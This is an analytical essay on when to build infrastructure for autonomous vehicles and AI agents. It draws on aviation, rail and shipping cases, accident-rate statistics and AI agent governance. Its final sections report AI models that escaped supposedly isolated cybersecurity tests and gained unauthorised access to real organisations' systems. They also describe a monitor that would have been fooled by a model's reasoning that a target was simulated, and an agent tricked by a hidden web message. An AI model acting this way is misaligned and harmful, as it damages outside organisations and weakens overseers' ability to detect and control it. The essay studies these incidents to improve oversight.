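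The FAA planned to install more than a thousand microwave landing systems (MLS) at a cost of well over $1 billion. It ordered the first batch of more than 170 in 1984, for less than $100 million, but cancelled the contract in 1989 after long delays. In 1994 it stopped developing MLS in favour of satellite navigation, and ICAO dropped the compulsory switch to MLS a year later. A few airports, including Heathrow, still used MLS for some years.

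Ruling out the microwave landing system (MLS) would have been unreasonable in 1978, when the first GPS satellite had only just been launched. But in 1988 Congress's auditor advised the FAA not to buy more MLS equipment until it had proved the benefits. GPS was by then a credible rival, although the American satellite system accurate enough to guide aircraft close to the runway did not enter service until 2003.

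The FAA's delays probably saved money, since airlines and airports had bought little by the time it changed course. Airliners also still use the old landing system. Keeping an old system until its replacement is proven costs money, but it makes choosing the wrong replacement much less damaging.

### A European mandate that came too early

Europe's data-link mandate failed for a different reason. In 2009 the European Commission required airliners flying above 28,500 feet to exchange text messages with controllers. Planners assumed that text would relieve crowded voice channels and that the chosen radio link could handle the traffic. Ground centres in the core area had until February 2013 to provide the service, and airlines had until February 2015 to refit existing aircraft.

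But connections dropped far more often than expected, forcing crews and controllers to return to voice radio. In 2015 the Commission gave the remaining ground centres until 2018 and airlines until 2020 to comply. Airlines that had met the original schedule had typically spent tens of thousands of euros per aircraft on equipment they could not use reliably, and some had to upgrade it. The link improved after engineers added radio channels and airlines fitted better units, so the investment was premature rather than wrong.

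The failure was largely foreseeable because a shared radio channel can work well in a small trial and badly in full service. As a simplified model, suppose radios transmit at random, and their messages would fill a share *G* of the channel's time if none overlapped. The chance that a given message avoids overlapping with another is:

*e*^(−2*G*)

About 96 per cent of messages get through cleanly when ten trial aircraft use 2 per cent of the channel, but only about 45 per cent do when 200 aircraft use 40 per cent. Real data-link radios do better because they check that the channel is clear before transmitting. But two ground stations may be too far apart to detect each other's signals, so their messages can still interfere at an airliner flying between them. The control centre at Maastricht had used data link since 2003, but with far fewer aircraft than the mandate would bring. Engineers could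 have tested the link earlier by adding artificial messages until the channel was as busy as they expected it to become.

### Tests before committing the money

A planner can ask four questions about any proposed system. The table applies them to the five investments.

| Investment | Useful before autonomy? | Could owners upgrade it? | Proved at scale first? | Who bore the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
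| ADS-B Out | Yes, for air traffic control | Yes, but early units needed costly work | Partly, in regional programmes | Owners of early units |
| ETCS | Yes, especially where old signals had worn out | Yes, at a high price | No; the specification kept changing | Train operators and track managers |
| Vehicle messages | Yes, once many cars had them | No; the new standard is incompatible | No | Road agencies, suppliers and other spectrum users |
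| Microwave landing | Yes, but the old system already worked | No; satellites need different receivers | No | The FAA, and a few airports and airlines |
| Data link | Yes, to relieve voice channels | Yes | No; only with few aircraft | Airlines that fitted it early |

All five systems had some use before autonomy, so the planner should ask a stricter question, which is whether the first buyer would benefit before anyone else bought. A driver with the only message radio in town gets nothing from it. A railway that replaces worn-out signals benefits even if neighbouring railways keep their old ones. If the first buyer would gain nothing, the planner needs a subsidy, a mandate or a small area where everyone can switch together. The planner should also check whether a sensor on the vehicle could soon do the same job.

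Before buying a system, the planner can test whether it can be upgraded by asking suppliers for a fixed price for the next major version. A supplier that refuses may expect the upgrade to be expensive. The purchase contract can also require spare processing power and replaceable radios, which cost less to include at the start than to add later.

A government that wants people to buy equipment early should share the risk that it will later change the standard. It could promise to accept, for ten years, equipment that meets today's standard, or else pay owners for the years remaining. If a unit costs €40,000 and the government abandons the standard after four years, the owner would receive €24,000. The promise would also make officials more careful, since the cost of a mistake would come out of their own budget. The promise should not stop a regulator from banning equipment that turns out to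 be unsafe.

Proving a system at scale takes time, and sometimes the delay costs more than the mistake a trial might prevent. Suppose equipping a fleet would cost €20 million, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the standard will fail and the equipment will be worthless. The expected loss is €6 million. A two-year trial that catches two-thirds of such failures would save €4 million on average, or €3 million after subtracting the trial's €1 million cost. But it would also delay the benefits by two years in the 70 per cent of cases where the standard succeeds. Waiting for the trial is therefore worthwhile only if the equipment's benefits are worth less than about €2.1 million a year. If they are worth more, the planner should start installing now and run the trial on the first vehicles, keeping the old system in service until the results are in.

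## Measuring whether early investment improved safety

A trial on the first vehicles is worth running only if people can tell afterwards whether the equipment made a difference. The idea that early investment improves safety combines three claims, and a study can support any one of them without settling the others. The first is that shared infrastructure might make vehicles with human operators safer. The second is that it might make autonomous vehicles safer, which doesn't follow from the first because software and people make different mistakes. The third is that building it early might prevent more harm than building it late, even after accounting for losses from early mistakes.

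### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a port installs radar monitoring, and collisions fall from ten in the year before to six in the year after. A one-year baseline is too short to show that the radar caused the drop, because ports often buy equipment after an unusually bad year, and collisions usually fall after such a year even without new equipment.

The port also needs exposure data, such as the number of ships that arrived. Six collisions among 3,000 arrivals is a worse record than ten among 6,000. It needs a comparison group too, perhaps a similar port without the radar. If collisions there also fell by 40 per cent, the radar probably did little. The port also has to check what else changed that year. If it also began requiring a local pilot on every tanker, nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to each measure.

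### What Capstone installed, and who paid

The best-documented example is Capstone, a programme to make flying safer in Alaska. Many Alaskan villages depend on small aircraft because they have no road or railway. Smith and Mundra's *Impact of ADS-B on Controller Workload* puts the state's accident rate at 2.5 times the American average. Around Bethel, the main hub of the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta in the south-west, radar could not detect aircraft below about 5,000 feet.

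The programme ran from 1999 to 2006, and the FAA supplied the aircraft equipment and the ground infrastructure, according to the FAA's *Capstone Project, 1999 to 2006*. By the end of 2004 it had equipped 208 aircraft in the Delta, 189 of them in commercial service. The programme installed much more than equipment for broadcasting aircraft positions.

| Equipment | What it provided | Accidents it might prevent |
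|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver, terrain data and cockpit display | The aircraft's position on a map of the ground | Flying into a hillside in cloud |
| ADS-B transmitter and receiver | Positions of other equipped aircraft | Mid-air collisions |
| Ground stations | Weather reports for pilots; aircraft positions for controllers and company dispatchers | Flying into bad weather; collisions |
| Weather stations and new instrument approaches | A safer way to land in poor visibility | Crashes near airports |

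Some of Capstone's benefit may have come from better cockpit equipment rather than from shared infrastructure. The terrain map doesn't need the ground stations, because it works from satellite signals and data stored on board. A planner who bought only the transmitters could not expect the same result.

### Why 22 accidents can be better than 14

The programme's final report, edited by Patrick Murphy, lists 22 accidents to equipped aircraft and 14 to unequipped ones from 2000 through 2004. Equipped aircraft could have had more accidents simply because they made more flights, so a fair comparison of safety must account for their share of the flying.

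| Equipped aircraft's share of flights | Their accident rate, compared with unequipped aircraft |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57% higher |
| 61% | The same |
| 70% | 33% lower |
| 80% | 61% lower |

The number of equipped aircraft gives a rough estimate of their true share of flights. Smith and Mundra's chart shows 2 equipped aircraft in 1999, then 78, 140, 189, 207 and 208. If those are year-end figures, the local fleet stayed at 208, and every aircraft flew equally often, equipped aircraft would have made about 69 per cent of the flights, and their accident rate would have been about 30 per cent lower. The evaluators themselves estimated a rate 40 per cent lower for equipped aircraft from 2000 through 2003.

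Both estimates rely on very few accidents. If equipped aircraft made 69 per cent of the flights and the equipment made no difference, they would still have 22 or fewer of the 36 accidents about one time in five.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the equipment from other changes over time. On the same assumptions, more than half of the flying without the equipment took place in 2000, compared with about 6 per cent of the flying with it. Anything else that made flying in Alaska safer after 2000 would therefore make the equipment look more effective. Other possible causes of improved safety include weather cameras, which the FAA began installing in the state at about the time Capstone started, and safety training for small airlines, which the Medallion Foundation, a non-profit organisation, began in the early 2000s. Another is the rise in the share of fitted aircraft that could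 fly on instruments in cloud, from 27 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2004.

### Comparing the Delta with the rest of Alaska

An interim assessment dealt with statewide changes by using the rest of Alaska as a comparison group. The accident rate fell by 30 per cent in the Capstone region and by 15 per cent elsewhere in the state. If the region would otherwise have followed the statewide trend, its rate would have fallen to 85 per cent of the earlier level. It actually fell to 70 per cent:

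0.70 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.82

The relative fall was therefore about 18 per cent. Reporting the full 30 per cent would have credited Capstone with improvements that also happened where it installed nothing.

This comparison has a different weakness, because the Delta is flat and wet while much of the rest of Alaska is mountainous. A run of bad weather in one area, a new airline with better pilots, or chance could account for an 18 per cent difference. Evaluators would need roughly 440 accidents before the change and 360 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming an 18 per cent fall at 95 per cent confidence. The Delta had 36 accidents in five years, or about seven a year, so it would take about 60 years to reach each of those totals.

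Evaluators can get results sooner by measuring something that happens more often than accidents. Smith and Mundra estimated from controllers' records of flights in May 2005 that the equipment, when it worked as intended, cut radio work with pilots by 18 per cent in bad weather. They also reported a survey answered by 14 of the 25 eligible controllers at the Anchorage centre. Eight said they needed less time to keep aircraft apart, and 11 said their operation was more efficient. However, easier work for controllers is only indirect evidence of safety.

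The same research shows why evaluators need to know whether an aircraft's equipment was working, not just whether it was installed. Capstone units identified each aircraft by a permanent code, but the controllers' computer used a different one. The computer sometimes created two tracks for one aircraft and then warned that they were about to collide. Engineers changed the system so that pilots entered a code in two places, but some pilots forgot, and controllers could not see their aircraft on ADS-B. If one of those aircraft had an accident, it would still count as an equipped aircraft.

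### What the evaluators could have collected

The evaluators regretted the gaps in their data. Nobody can count an aircraft's 1998 flights after the fact, so a planner has to start collecting data before the first installation. At a minimum, the planner needs a monthly count of flights for each aircraft, the date its equipment started working and any periods when the equipment failed. The planner should also record the aircraft type, the pilot's experience and any other safety programme the operator joins.

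The order of installation also affects how well a safety benefit can be measured. The FAA paid to equip nearly every local commercial aircraft, so the equipment did not go only to the most careful or richest owners. But this left few unequipped flights for comparison, since by the end of 2004 equipped aircraft made 99 per cent of the commercial flights by locally based propeller aircraft. The workshops could not equip all 208 aircraft at once, so the FAA could have set the order by lottery. Every owner would still have got the equipment, and for about three years the later half of the fleet would have been a fair comparison for the earlier half. There would still have been too few accidents to measure a small benefit, but a lottery would have made records of close calls or flights into bad weather much more informative.

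### The later studies

Daniel Howell and Jennifer King, contractors for the FAA, returned to the question with more years of data, studying air taxis, the small commercial aircraft that serve Alaskan villages, from 2005 to 2017. According to Croft's *Better With ADS-B The Proof is In*, air taxis with ADS-B In had an accident rate 55 per cent lower than those without, which meant about 90 accidents avoided. These figures imply that equipped aircraft had about 74 accidents where the unequipped rate would have produced about 164, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The FAA had expected a 20 per cent reduction.

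But the equipment seems unlikely to account for the whole reduction in accidents. The Alaskan analysis counted all accidents, while Smith and Mundra note that the leading causes in the state were problems with landing, take-off and machinery. A traffic display does little to prevent a burst tyre or an engine failure. If the accidents Capstone was meant to prevent were less than half of the total, as that ranking suggests, even perfect equipment could not have cut the total by 55 per cent. Operators with ADS-B In probably also had better-maintained aircraft or better-trained pilots.

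Howell and King found no statistically significant reduction in fatal accidents in Alaska, which is another reason for doubt. Collisions and flights into hillsides are among the deadliest accidents, so equipment that prevented them should have reduced fatal accidents at least as much as minor ones.

Their study of the 48 contiguous states avoided part of this problem by counting only accidents that the equipment could plausibly affect. It covered private aircraft and air taxis from 2013 to 2017. The magazine Aviation Safety published the rates, which can be used to estimate the numbers of accidents.

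| Accident type | Equipped aircraft had | At the unequipped rate they would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | 0 | 3 |
| Weather-related | 33 | 59 |
| Flying a working aircraft into the ground | 0 | 5 |
| The same, in bad weather | 1 | 5 |
| All four | 34 | 72 |
| Fatal accidents among these | 2 | 18 |

The 53 per cent reduction in the total comes mostly from weather accidents. There were no mid-air collisions, but only about three were expected, so there was roughly a 7 per cent chance of having none even if the risk had not changed. Howell and King therefore did not claim a significant effect on collisions, the risk most relevant to vehicles that have to avoid each other.

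Howell and King estimated exposure in two ways. One used the equipped share of the fleet, which assumes that equipped aircraft fly as much as others. The other used hourly counts of equipped and unequipped aircraft in the air. The results were close, at 53 and 48 per cent, so errors in the flight totals probably don't explain the difference.

The larger problem is that owners chose whether to buy the equipment, since neither ADS-B Out nor ADS-B In was compulsory yet. Those who bought it early may also have practised more or cancelled more flights in bad weather. Howell told AOPA that the analysis does not prove the equipment could have prevented the other group's accidents. The FAA office that runs ADS-B commissioned the work, and AOPA expected the results to help justify more ground stations, which is a reason to repeat the analysis independently.

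However, many pilots use portable receivers that the FAA's monitoring system might not identify. If the study counted those pilots as unequipped, it may have understated the benefit of receiving traffic and weather data.

### Dover Strait: collisions before and after traffic lanes

Ships collided 60 times in the Dover Strait between 1956 and 1960, and 16 times over a similar period about 20 years later, according to the International Maritime Organization. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 73 per cent fall from a count that large.

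A change in traffic cannot explain the improvement either. When ships move independently, the number of encounters grows with the square of the traffic, so halving the traffic would cut encounters by three-quarters. Traffic through the strait would have had to fall by almost half to produce the improvement, but the strait remained one of the busiest waterways in the world.

The cause of the fall is harder to establish. In 1967 authorities introduced voluntary separate lanes for ships heading in opposite directions. In January 1971 the freighter *Paracas*, going the wrong way along a lane, hit the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*. Two more ships struck wreckage at the site within seven weeks, and about 50 people died in all. British coastguards began monitoring the strait by radar in 1972, and since 1977 the international collision rules have required ships using the lanes to travel in each lane's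 set direction. Ships' own radar also improved over the same years.

Two totals 20 years apart can't separate the effects of these measures. Yearly counts would help, because a drop that began in 1968 would suggest that the lanes were responsible, while a drop that began in 1973 would suggest the coastguard was. Counting each type of collision separately would also help. Lanes should mostly prevent collisions between ships meeting head-on and do less for ferries crossing the strait, so the ferries are a useful comparison group.

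Even without that detail, there is strong evidence that the whole package helped human crews. But the authorities started building it years after the collisions of the late 1950s and made it compulsory even later. Dover shows that infrastructure built late can work well, though an earlier start might have saved the people who died in 1971.

### What driverless metros can show

Driverless metros provide the closest thing to direct evidence about full autonomy. They have carried passengers since 1981, and no passenger appears to have died in a collision or derailment on one, although there have been serious accidents.

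| Place and year | What happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 1993 | A train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers | More than 200 injured |
| Yokohama, 2019 | A train left a terminus backwards and hit the buffers | More than a dozen injured |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | An empty train under manual control hit a driverless one | More than 200 injured |
| Shanghai, 2022 | Platform doors trapped a passenger beside a train | One killed |

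At Yokohama, a broken wire kept the direction command from reaching the motors, and the protection system did not detect that the train was going the wrong way. A driver would probably have noticed within a second or two. In Kuala Lumpur, the danger came from the person driving the empty train. A planner should count accidents during manual recovery as part of a driverless system's record, because some recoveries are unavoidable.

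Human-driven metros have had much deadlier accidents than driverless ones. In 1975, a London Underground train ran into the end of a tunnel at Moorgate, and in 2006, a train in Valencia derailed after taking a curve too fast. Each accident killed 43 people. Automatic train protection could have stopped both trains with a driver still in the cab, so comparing driverless metros with all other metros wrongly attributes the benefits of the protection system and the fences to the driverless software. The fair comparison is with human-driven metros that have the same protection, platform doors and signalling.

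Comparing a line before and after it was automated keeps the route and most of the passengers the same, but may not separate the effect of automation from that of other changes made at the same time. Paris converted Line 1 from human drivers to full automation in 2011 and 2012, and the operator installed platform doors for the conversion. Any fall in the number of people hit by trains would therefore be mainly due to the doors.

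Driverless metros probably carry enough passengers for a proper study. Suppose a well-protected human-driven metro has one fatal train accident per 5 billion journeys. Researchers would need about 15 billion driverless journeys without one to be 95 per cent confident that the driverless rate is lower. If each line carried 50 million passengers a year, the 48 lines that the Danish transport ministry counted would reach that total in just over six years. Operators would have to pool their accident and passenger numbers, including manual recoveries, and compare them with those of similar human-driven lines.

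Such a study would show whether driverless metros are safe, but not how much of that safety comes from the infrastructure. To measure that, researchers would have to compare driverless lines that have different infrastructure. Vancouver's SkyTrain, for example, has run without drivers since the 1980s with open platforms and sensors that detect people on the track, while other cities use platform doors. Doors also protect people from human-driven trains, so the comparison should include human-driven lines with and without them. It would be good evidence that autonomy depends on doors if they saved many more lives on the driverless lines.

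Nobody runs a driverless passenger metro that lacks both train protection and control over who gets onto the track, and it would be wrong to run one just to create a comparison group. The evidence that autonomous trains need this infrastructure therefore comes mostly from engineering tests like those in the Dutch trial.

### Testing whether early beats late

None of these accident studies fully tests whether building early is better than building late. Howell and King compared aircraft with and without equipment, and the Dover comparison is between two periods in one place. The evidence on American positive train control and the studies linking ICAO's audit scores to accident rates have the same limitation.

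Capstone's interim assessment comes closest to measuring the effect of investing early, because the Delta got its equipment before most of the state. If the 18 per cent relative fall was real, people there benefited while others waited, as they would from any equipment that works. It is harder to establish whether the Delta remained safer than other regions after they got the equipment too.

Suppose two similar regions each have ten accidents a year. The early region installs equipment that cuts the number to eight, while the late region waits five years. By then, the early region has avoided ten accidents. But if the late region can then buy a better version that cuts its number to seven a year, and the early region can't afford to replace its own, their total accidents will be equal after another ten years. A study that ended after five years would show the benefit of building early but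 miss the late region's subsequent gains.

Learning between regions complicates the comparison further. The FAA says Capstone's success laid the groundwork for installing ADS-B across the country. Engineers discovered the clash of identity codes while the program covered only about 200 aircraft in one corner of Alaska, so fixing it cost far less than it would have nationally, and other regions avoided the problem. Comparing accident rates between the Delta and those regions would miss this benefit, and could even make the early investment look worse because its lessons helped the other regions improve.

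A proper test would compare several regions that built early with several that built late, follow both groups for years after the late ones had finished, and count refits and abandoned equipment as well as accidents. It would also need to account for why some regions built early, because if the most dangerous places build first, early investment will appear to go with more accidents.

Regulators could run something like this test for autonomy with drones. Some American waiver holders already use traffic services and others don't, so the two groups could be compared over similar terrain. They would need one definition of a close encounter and a count of each operator's flight hours.

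Suppose drones without traffic services have one close encounter per 1,000 flight hours, and the services prevent 20 per cent of these encounters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, regulators would need about 350,000 flight hours in each group. A large delivery industry could supply those hours fairly quickly. Regulators should start collecting the data before traffic services become compulsory everywhere, because after that there will be no flights without the services to use as a comparison.

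## Applying the same order to AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes businesses and consumers rapidly deploying agents for shopping, customer service and programming, often putting new features ahead of security. It is therefore too late to build all the infrastructure and oversight before agents enter service, but governments and companies can still decide what must be in place before agents get more power, such as larger budgets or control of machinery.

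Most of the transport sequence has a counterpart for agents, but few of the counterparts are finished.

| In transport | For agents | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and identity broadcasts | An ID tied to a person or company | Usable standards inside companies; early work for consumers |
| Traffic services | Separate channels for agents | Several protocols, none universal |
| Train protection | Outside controls that can block an action | In some products, without a common standard |
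| Recorders and near-miss reports | Logs and incident reports | Mostly voluntary |
| A regulator that can refuse | A frontier AI regulator, for the most capable models | Proposed in Congress; European rules postponed |

### What agent infrastructure would include

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest set of proposals. It distinguishes changes to the agent, such as training, from shared systems outside the agent. It compares training to driving lessons, and the shared systems to traffic lights and speed cameras.

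Some of the proposals would establish who is responsible. *Identity binding* links an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action. *Certification* gives others checked information about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and permissions, because two copies of the same program may behave differently.

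Other proposals would shape what agents do. An *agent channel* would keep their traffic apart from human traffic, so a website could suspend agents during an incident and still serve people. An *oversight layer* would watch for risky actions and let someone stop them. After something goes wrong, *incident reporting* would collect accounts from people and other agents, and a *rollback* would cancel or reverse the agent's action.

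Tracing an agent is harder than tracing a ship because agents have no general register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) claims to be the first work to define the problem formally. It proposes a way for companies that supply agents to identify an agent's owner without registering every agent in advance.

### One purchase, with and without it

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy an office chair and spend no more than €300. The agent finds one for €290, misreads the order form and orders ten.

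| Stage | Without agent infrastructure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The agent uses Ana's password, so the shop thinks it is dealing with Ana | The agent gives its own ID, and an intermediary confirms that a real person is responsible |
| Checking permission | The shop can't tell what Ana allowed | A certificate gives her €300 limit |
| Ordering | The shop charges her €2,900 | An oversight layer pauses the order and asks Ana |
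| If she approves by mistake | She has to argue with the shop, whose records show that she ordered ten chairs | The shop cancels the order under a rule agreed beforehand |
| Afterwards | Each shop sees one odd order | Reports from many shops show the same fault in one software version |

A court could use the ID to establish whether Ana, the agent or the shop caused a mistake, but the ID doesn't settle who should pay for it. Chan and colleagues leave that to the law.

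Each safeguard also has drawbacks. Shops may resist rollbacks because cancelled orders make demand harder to predict. Easy refunds also give Ana and the agent's developer less reason to be careful. An insurance policy with an excess could partly correct this. Some harm, such as a leaked medical record, can't be reversed. IDs can help attackers pick out valuable targets, and linking actions to people can discourage whistleblowers.

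Ana may also stop reading the approval requests if she gets 50 a day. NIST warns of this "consent fatigue" and points to approved "flight plans" as one remedy. Ana would approve a set of actions in advance, as a drone operator files a route, and the agent would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan.

Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks help even if few others adopt them, while an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. They take no position on what to build first, but this difference favours starting with spending limits, logs and rollbacks, because the first buyer benefits immediately. IDs could start inside a single marketplace or bank that can require them from every agent it deals with.

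### Standards and reporting duties

The US standards agency, NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions about how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company might identify them.

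By August NIST could point to existing standards that let a company give each of its agents a separate, short-lived credential with narrow permissions. For consumer agents, however, work on credentials that link an agent to its user was still at an early stage. A shop may be unable to tell the two apart, especially if the user has given the agent a password. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covered how to design identity systems for agents.

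Incident reporting developed in a similar way. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* was still "sketching the problem space" for NIST. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI systems. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, and a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The practices include notifying affected parties and the government.

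This shared vocabulary is useful, but it leaves out some of what can go wrong for Ana. If a criminal's hidden message tricks her agent into buying something, the purchase counts as instructed under the definition, so the trick would not primarily count as a control incident. The practices are also aimed mainly at organisations that train or test very capable agents, though they may apply to companies that deploy them.

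Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents, but the rule that implements it is not yet in force. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that operators would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its legal deadline for the rule and was still waiting for White House review in November 2026. Even after the rule takes effect, it will cover AI agents only when they are involved in cyber incidents at those operators.

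State laws target AI developers more directly but use narrower triggers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with an earlier federal draft. The state definitions of a "critical safety incident" generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The federal draft did not require harm but left out the deception cases. A good reporting rule would cover both deception and incidents that cause no harm, since the warnings before the Washington air collision were mostly about events that hurt nobody.

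### Who could refuse

No US agency has a general power to refuse an AI agent or the model behind it. On 23 July, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a bill meant to create such a power. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, says that as introduced it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances.

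The July bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, which drew heavy criticism for letting federal law override state rules on some issues. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would still override new state laws on incident reporting, risk disclosure and outside audits for the most advanced models. It would generally leave states free to regulate how AI is deployed and used.

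A regulator with the power to suspend models would face the staffing problem that the FAA had with Boeing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the strength of a pre-release check is limited by the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. It adds that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

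Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, prefers private verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI moves faster than any law, so the government should rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could bring in scarce experts, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay the verifiers, as shipowners do with classification societies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning. It certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Freedman's approach would therefore need a regulator to assign the verifiers or recheck their work.

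### Europe's law arrived before its standards

The European Union passed the AI Act first and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, unlike one that books meeting rooms.

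The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The standards needed to put them into practice were not ready. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

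Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay should give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Aviation supports this argument, because airlines that met Europe's original data-link deadline bought equipment they could not use reliably. Similarly, a company that designs its own compliance procedures now may have to replace them when the standard appears. This would be hardest for small companies, which have the fewest resources to do the work twice.

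The argument against delay is that the systems are already in use. Suppose a hiring system screens 30,000 people a year and wrongly rejects one in 100, and the required checks would halve that. The 16-month delay would then lead to 200 more wrongful rejections. Delay also penalises companies that prepared on time and gives others a reason to expect another extension. After Congress extended the deadline for positive train control, people died in accidents the system could have prevented.

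The EU could have postponed only the duties that depend on finished standards, such as showing that a system is accurate enough. Companies can name a responsible person, keep logs and give rejected applicants someone to contact without waiting for a standard. Applying those duties on the original date would have protected some people and produced evidence for the standards writers. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

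### What identification and reporting would have changed

Agents have already caused the kind of incident these systems are meant to catch. On 21 July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached another company's real systems. Its rival Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The table combines Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) with the company's fuller account from September.

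| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | First incident, which nobody notices |
| April | First of three later incidents |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews 141,006 test runs and finds the three later incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the three organisations affected, but cannot reach one of them |
| August | It finds the January incident while preparing records for outside investigators |

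An agent ID alone would probably not have prevented the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so an ID would have protected them only if their systems had automatically checked for one and refused visitors without it. Few services can refuse such visitors as long as ordinary software has no ID either. A test team that believes its agent is offline also has little reason to give it an ID for the outside world. But once somebody noticed an intrusion, an ID would have helped them find the company responsible much faster.

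A separate control on the connection would have helped more. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to a list of approved addresses where possible and sending their traffic through a monitored gateway. Like train protection, a gateway works whether or not the agent is right about its situation. The agencies also recommend telling the agent exactly what its task covers, which none of the prompts in these tests did. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

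A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference if it ran from discovery, because Anthropic contacted the organisations about three days after finding the incidents. Finding them took much longer, about three months for the earliest of the April cases and seven for the January one. A duty to search the logs regularly would have addressed that delay. Searching is hard at this scale, since one person spending a minute on each of the 141,006 runs would need about 2,350 hours. The AI agent Anthropic used for the first search missed the transcripts containing the January incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

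The sequence of events is good evidence that sharing reports helps. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found three incidents by the following day. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at the time and reported it, its own staff and other developers could have checked their tests before April.

The records also needed careful interpretation. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' written reasoning as evidence that they believed the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote. One of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target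 was simulated. Investigators should therefore treat an agent's stated reasons like a driver's statement and check them against what the agent did.

Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. An air accident investigator would have that access by law, whether or not the company agreed. The lack of such a legal right is the largest gap that an accountability audit would find in the case.

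### Where the transport analogy breaks down

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which the institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test. Isolation could not have been the safeguard there, and it can't be for Ana's agent, which needs the internet to buy a chair. Driverless metros began behind fences, but agents have no agreed equivalent. Agents that can use ordinary websites can avoid dedicated channels, so Chan and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use such channels may be urgent. A limit on permissions is probably the closest substitute for a fence. An agent that can read a bank account but not make payments can't empty the account, though it can still leak information.

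People disagree about how far the comparison with vehicles holds. In replies to NIST's August post, one reader who is developing a system for licensing agents argued that they should be licensed exactly as cars are. Another objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. A third pointed out that an agent can switch tools or pass work to another agent after getting permission, so the task can drift from what the user wanted even when each authorisation is valid.

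These objections are strongest for agents with many purposes. A container ship's purpose doesn't change, so its operational envelope can list the winds, routes and traffic it is allowed to operate in. An agent might book travel in the morning and screen job applicants in the afternoon, which would move it into the AI Act's high-risk category without any change to its software. Regulators can partly address this by approving specific powers, such as making payments or rejecting applicants, instead of the whole agent, but nobody can test every combination in advance.

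Running many copies of an agent also changes how quickly evidence and failures accumulate. If a company's agents complete 10 million tasks a day, they could complete 3 million in about seven hours. If those tasks were independent and none failed seriously, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the serious failure rate was below one in a million. Ten ships would need 37 years to provide the equivalent evidence in operating hours. But a faulty update that ruins one task in 10,000 would ruin 1,000 on its first day. Releasing the update to 1 per cent of the copies first would cut that to ten. The tasks may also not be independent, because one malicious web page could mislead every copy that reads it. Millions of successes before the page appeared would then be weak evidence that the agents would remain reliable afterwards.

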